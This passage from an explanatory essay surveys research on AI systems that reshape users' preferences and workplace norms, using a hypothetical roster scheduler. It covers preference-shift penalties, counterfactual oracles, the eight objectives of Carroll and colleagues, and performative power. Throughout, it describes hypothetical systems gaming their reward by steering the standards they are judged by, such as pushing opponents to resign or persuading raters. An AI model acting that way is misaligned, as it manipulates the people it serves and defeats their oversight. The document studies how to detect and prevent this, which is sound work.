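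Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the default. Developers can simulate a policy they trust, assume some rule for how people's views develop, or assume that views stay the same. When the researchers tested these in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, all three reduced but did not eliminate the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

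Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that a system that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable. A norm about rosters probably isn't. Each posted roster is evidence of how colleagues share the work, so a scheduler would still influence the norm even if it had nothing to gain from changing it.

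The default is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, experiments can't identify path-specific effects without further assumptions. For the next month's staffing, developers need last month's roster to have happened, since it determines who is tired and who is owed a free evening, but for the workers' views they need it *not* to have happened. They can arrange both only in a simulation, and its accuracy depends on how well it models the workers.

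"Without the system" could also mean several things. The old supervisor might still be writing the rosters, or the managers might have bought another company's scheduler, and either would have taught the workers something. Developers also have to decide what to treat as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but allowed the system to build loyalty. If the developers protected the views of present staff but not who stays on the staff, the scheduler could still gain by giving opponents of bidding such bad shifts that they resigned.

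Even with a perfect estimate, the target could reward the scheduler for imposing a rule that workers reject. For example, the scheduler's own seniority rosters might keep seniority popular, so that only 30 workers accept bidding after 20 months. The target would still reward bidding if the workers would have accepted it without those rosters.

### Penalties for shifting people

A softer approach lets the system gain from changed preferences but also scores it by other standards. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored a recommender on how well its choices suited three sets of preferences: those the user currently had, those she started with, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the last set "natural" and use it to approximate what she would prefer if there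 were no recommender. This would work badly for assigning late shifts, because a random roster is a lottery, which is itself a rule about fairness.

The table shows scores for two recommenders trained to plan ahead, both tested on simulated users.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" | −1.09 | 4.57 |

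Without the penalty, the recommender changed users so much that its choices had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree.

Real developers can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the harmful one's total score (8.91 instead of the true 6.33) and slightly underestimated the penalized one's (14.87 instead of 16.05). For late shifts, such a model would also have to predict cascades, which can depend on whether a group of workers needs to see 30% support or 31%.

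A penalty discourages influence but doesn't rule it out. If the scheduler's score gave equal weight to all three standards, seniority would earn 3 points a month, one under each. After a successful campaign, bidding would also earn 3, all from the workers' current standard, so the scheduler would never make up for the four lost months. But if bidding earned 4 points a month, changing the norm would give the scheduler a higher total after 16 months. To choose the weights, developers would need to know in advance how much the scheduler could gain.

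### Shorter planning horizons

Developers can also stop the scheduler from looking far ahead. In the example, reshaping the norm earns more than complying with it only over more than six months, or more than three if a cascade helps. If developers scored the scheduler in separate three-month periods, with nothing carried over, promoting bidding would never earn more than complying.

Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce unwanted influence. In a 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can make the benefits of other influence too small to justify its initial drawbacks. But it also leaves out any drawbacks that come later, as with clickbait.

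In the 2022 simulation, a recommender that planned only one step ahead moved users in the same direction as the one that planned further ahead, though it moved them less. A short horizon also makes the scheduler worse at its job, since sharing out late shifts fairly over a year requires looking beyond this month. Even with a short horizon, selection among different versions can still favour slow influence.

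### Predictions that nobody reads

A forecaster can't make its prediction come true if nobody reads it, but an unread prediction is also useless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) address this problem with a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system whose developers score it only on the answers that nobody reads.

Suppose the scheduler forecasts what share of workers will call bidding fair in the next survey. In one month out of ten, chosen at random, a computer seals the forecast and later compares it with the survey. The scheduler's reward is

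I × S(F, o)

where o is the forecast, F the survey result, and S a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the computer seals the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. In the other nine months the managers publish the forecast, and the scheduler earns nothing however accurate it proves. It doesn't know which kind of month it is in, so it does best by always forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the system has no incentive to influence the first.

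These forecasts can be honest and still be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, it had no effect. If people saw it, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6, and for which the network forecast 6, therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. (An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5.)

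The scheduler's published forecasts would also keep changing the norm, even though the design removes the reason to choose a forecast for its effect. If the workers tend to side with the majority, as in the earlier model, an honest forecast of 30% support for bidding reduces support to 16%.

The method also relies on each question being a separate episode, with the system shut down before anyone reads the answer. Norms carry over from one month to the next, so if the developers rewarded the scheduler for its total over a year, it could use the published months to make opinion more uniform and the sealed months easier to predict. Some questions don't suit the method at all. To score a forecast of how workers would feel about bidding after trying it, the managers would have to introduce bidding in the sealed months too.

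*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which forecasts are sealed only in the model the system uses for planning. The managers would never have to withhold a forecast, but they would depend on that model being right about what happens when nobody reads one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the system to a short list of safe ones. They warn against using it for questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. "Which rule will the workers favour next year, seniority or bidding?" is that kind of question, because either of the two answers might lead the workers to favour that rule.

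All these methods apply to forecasts. The scheduler also issues rosters, and workers have to read those to know when to come in.

### Changes that come through an agreed procedure

The managers could instead let the workers decide when their standard has changed. For example, they could vote every December, and the scheduler would have to follow whichever rule won the last vote. A gradual drift towards bidding would then earn the scheduler no reward until the workers had approved it. If the workers decided to switch for their own reasons, the scheduler would follow the new rule, which a permanently fixed anchor would not allow.

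The scheduler would still gain from winning the vote. If it argued for bidding while issuing seniority rosters, it would lose nothing during the campaign and earn 24 extra points in the year after a victory. The managers could remove this incentive by awarding the same number of points for running either rule well. But they would need to know how well each rule can run, because if they set too easy a standard for seniority, the scheduler would gain by defending it.

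Someone else must also run the vote, because the choice of question or month can influence the result, as it can with a survey. Even a rule that wins a properly run vote may be unfair to the workers who voted against it.

A public vote suits norms in one respect, because the result coordinates expectations, as the poll did in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. But most norms change through complaints, example and gossip. If the workers gradually began letting parents of small children choose first, a target defined only by votes would not reflect the change. For a general chatbot, it also isn't obvious who would get to vote.

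Carroll and colleagues point out a related gap in their mathematical model, which lets people rate the system's actions but not say directly whether they want it to change their standards. A vote on whether the scheduler may try out bidding for three months would let the workers say whether they want that change before the trial could influence their answer.

### Eight objectives compared

In the same 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when people's standards change. They proposed the fifth and the eighth themselves. The table applies all eight to the scheduler.

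| Objective | Standard used to judge the rosters | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | What workers accept each month | Changing the norm pays |
| Final reward | What workers accept at the end | Changing the norm pays even more |
| Initial reward | What workers accepted at the start | Holds workers to the old norm |
| Natural shifts reward | What workers would accept without the scheduler | Can't help them find a better rule, and may still influence them |
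| Constrained real-time reward | What workers accept each month, but acceptance must develop as it would have without the scheduler | May leave nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | What workers accept this month, ignoring later months | Rewards quick tricks and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the workers could come to hold | May permit only inaction |

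Final reward is worse than real-time reward because later approval is also credited to the campaign. If at least 50 workers accept bidding at the end of the year, each of the 12 months of bidding rosters earns 3 points, for a total of 36. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary chatbot training. People rate an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can gain by persuading them that the answer was good.

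The last objective is the most cautious. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means the system's behaviour must be at least as good as doing nothing by every standard people could come to hold. "Pareto" adds that any other permitted behaviour that is better by one of those standards must be worse by another. The scheduler could correct a double booking, which supporters of either rule would welcome, but it probably couldn't shift anyone's support from seniority to bidding. If nothing passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

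They conclude that every objective on the list either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They support this with small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants are changing.

### Measuring a system's power over a norm

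Whichever target the managers choose, they need to know how much influence the scheduler has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for companies that run algorithms:

P = the largest value, over the actions f that the company could take, of the average of E[dist(z, z_f)]

Here z is some fact about a person under the company's current behaviour, z_f is the same fact if the company does f instead, and dist is the distance between them. E is the expected value over everyone affected. If z is 1 for a worker who finds bidding fair and 0 for one who doesn't, P is at least the largest change in the share of workers who find it fair.

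The two workplaces from the discussion of forecasts differ greatly on this measure. Suppose the scheduler publishes 30% but could publish any other figure. In the workplace where workers side with the majority, publishing 100% would raise the true share from 16% to 100%, so P is at least 0.84. In the less responsive workplace, it would raise the share from 30% to 65%, so P is at least 0.35.

The measure is useful because it limits what a system can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the advantage of taking one's own influence into account, compared with fitting current data well, is at most a constant times P, so a company with no performative power gains no such advantage. In their theoretical market, personalization increases a company's power and competition reduces it. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, neither has any. That result is less reassuring for norms,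 because a worker who switches to another chatbot is still subject to the norms of the same workforce. Röttger and colleagues also found that models from different companies distort opinions in much the same direction.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in practice. Its case study was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, and the researchers recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Combining lower placement with advertisements or shopping boxes cut them by 66%. Each figure is a lower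 bound on Google's power, because that power depends on the most effective change Google could make.

The researchers didn't need Google's cooperation or knowledge of its algorithm. A trade union could study a scheduler similarly, for example with an app that showed workers different summaries of the same roster. But to study a norm, it would have to randomize something other than individuals.

### Why whole communities have to be compared

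Hardt and Mendler-Dünner infer a company's power over everyone from single searches by assuming that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's behaviour, an assumption statisticians call *no interference*. This is reasonable for searches over a short period, since people rarely see one another's clicks, but it can't hold for a norm, which exists because people respond to one another.

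In the workplace described earlier, 10 workers always back bidding, 20 join once they believe support is 15%, 30 join at 30%, and the last 40 join at 55%. Researchers send a false report of 15% support to 50 workers chosen at random. About 10 of the 20 who need 15% receive it and join, which raises true support to 20%. The other 10 then join, and the cascade brings in everyone else. The researchers would find 100% support both among workers who received the report and among those who didn't, and would conclude that it had no effect, although it changed the whole workplace.

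A smaller trial could mislead the researchers in another way. If they sent the report to only 8 workers, it would probably reach one or two of those who need 15%, and support would rise to 11 or 12 and stop there. That result would be accurate, but the researchers might wrongly expect that sending the report to everyone would have an equally small effect per person.

Both trials also leave out the effect of workers knowing that all their colleagues have seen the same report. Researchers can't vary this knowledge while treating each worker separately.

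Researchers can avoid these problems by randomizing whole communities. A supplier with 40 customers could install the scheduler in 20 randomly chosen workplaces now and in the other 20 a year later. Researchers would survey workers at all 40 at the start and end of the year about the rule and what they expect of one another. The difference between the two groups would include cascades and everything else workers pass on to one another within a workplace.

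The price is a much smaller effective sample. A standard formula divides the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each workplace and ρ measures how similar the answers within a workplace are. If 40 workplaces have 100 workers each and ρ is 0.1, the 4,000 workers provide about as much information as 367 independent people. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much as 79. Strong norms make colleagues' answers more alike, so the method is least precise where shared expectations matter most. Researchers should also report how many workplaces switched rules, since an average rise of 10 points could mean a slight shift everywhere or a complete change in a few places.

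The workplaces without the scheduler could also supply the baseline that path-specific objectives and shift penalties need. If acceptance of bidding rose by 4 points there over the year, the managers of a workplace that started at 30 could set its target as if acceptance were now 34. Its scheduler couldn't change that figure, so changing the norm would earn it nothing. But 34 is only an estimate based on other workplaces. Without the scheduler, acceptance in this one might have changed by a different amount, perhaps because of a popular supervisor or a bad winter.

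The comparison also has to start early, because workers change jobs and talk to friends in the same trade, so the scheduler's influence would gradually reach workplaces that don't have it. With a general chatbot that most people already use, researchers have hardly any unaffected communities to compare.
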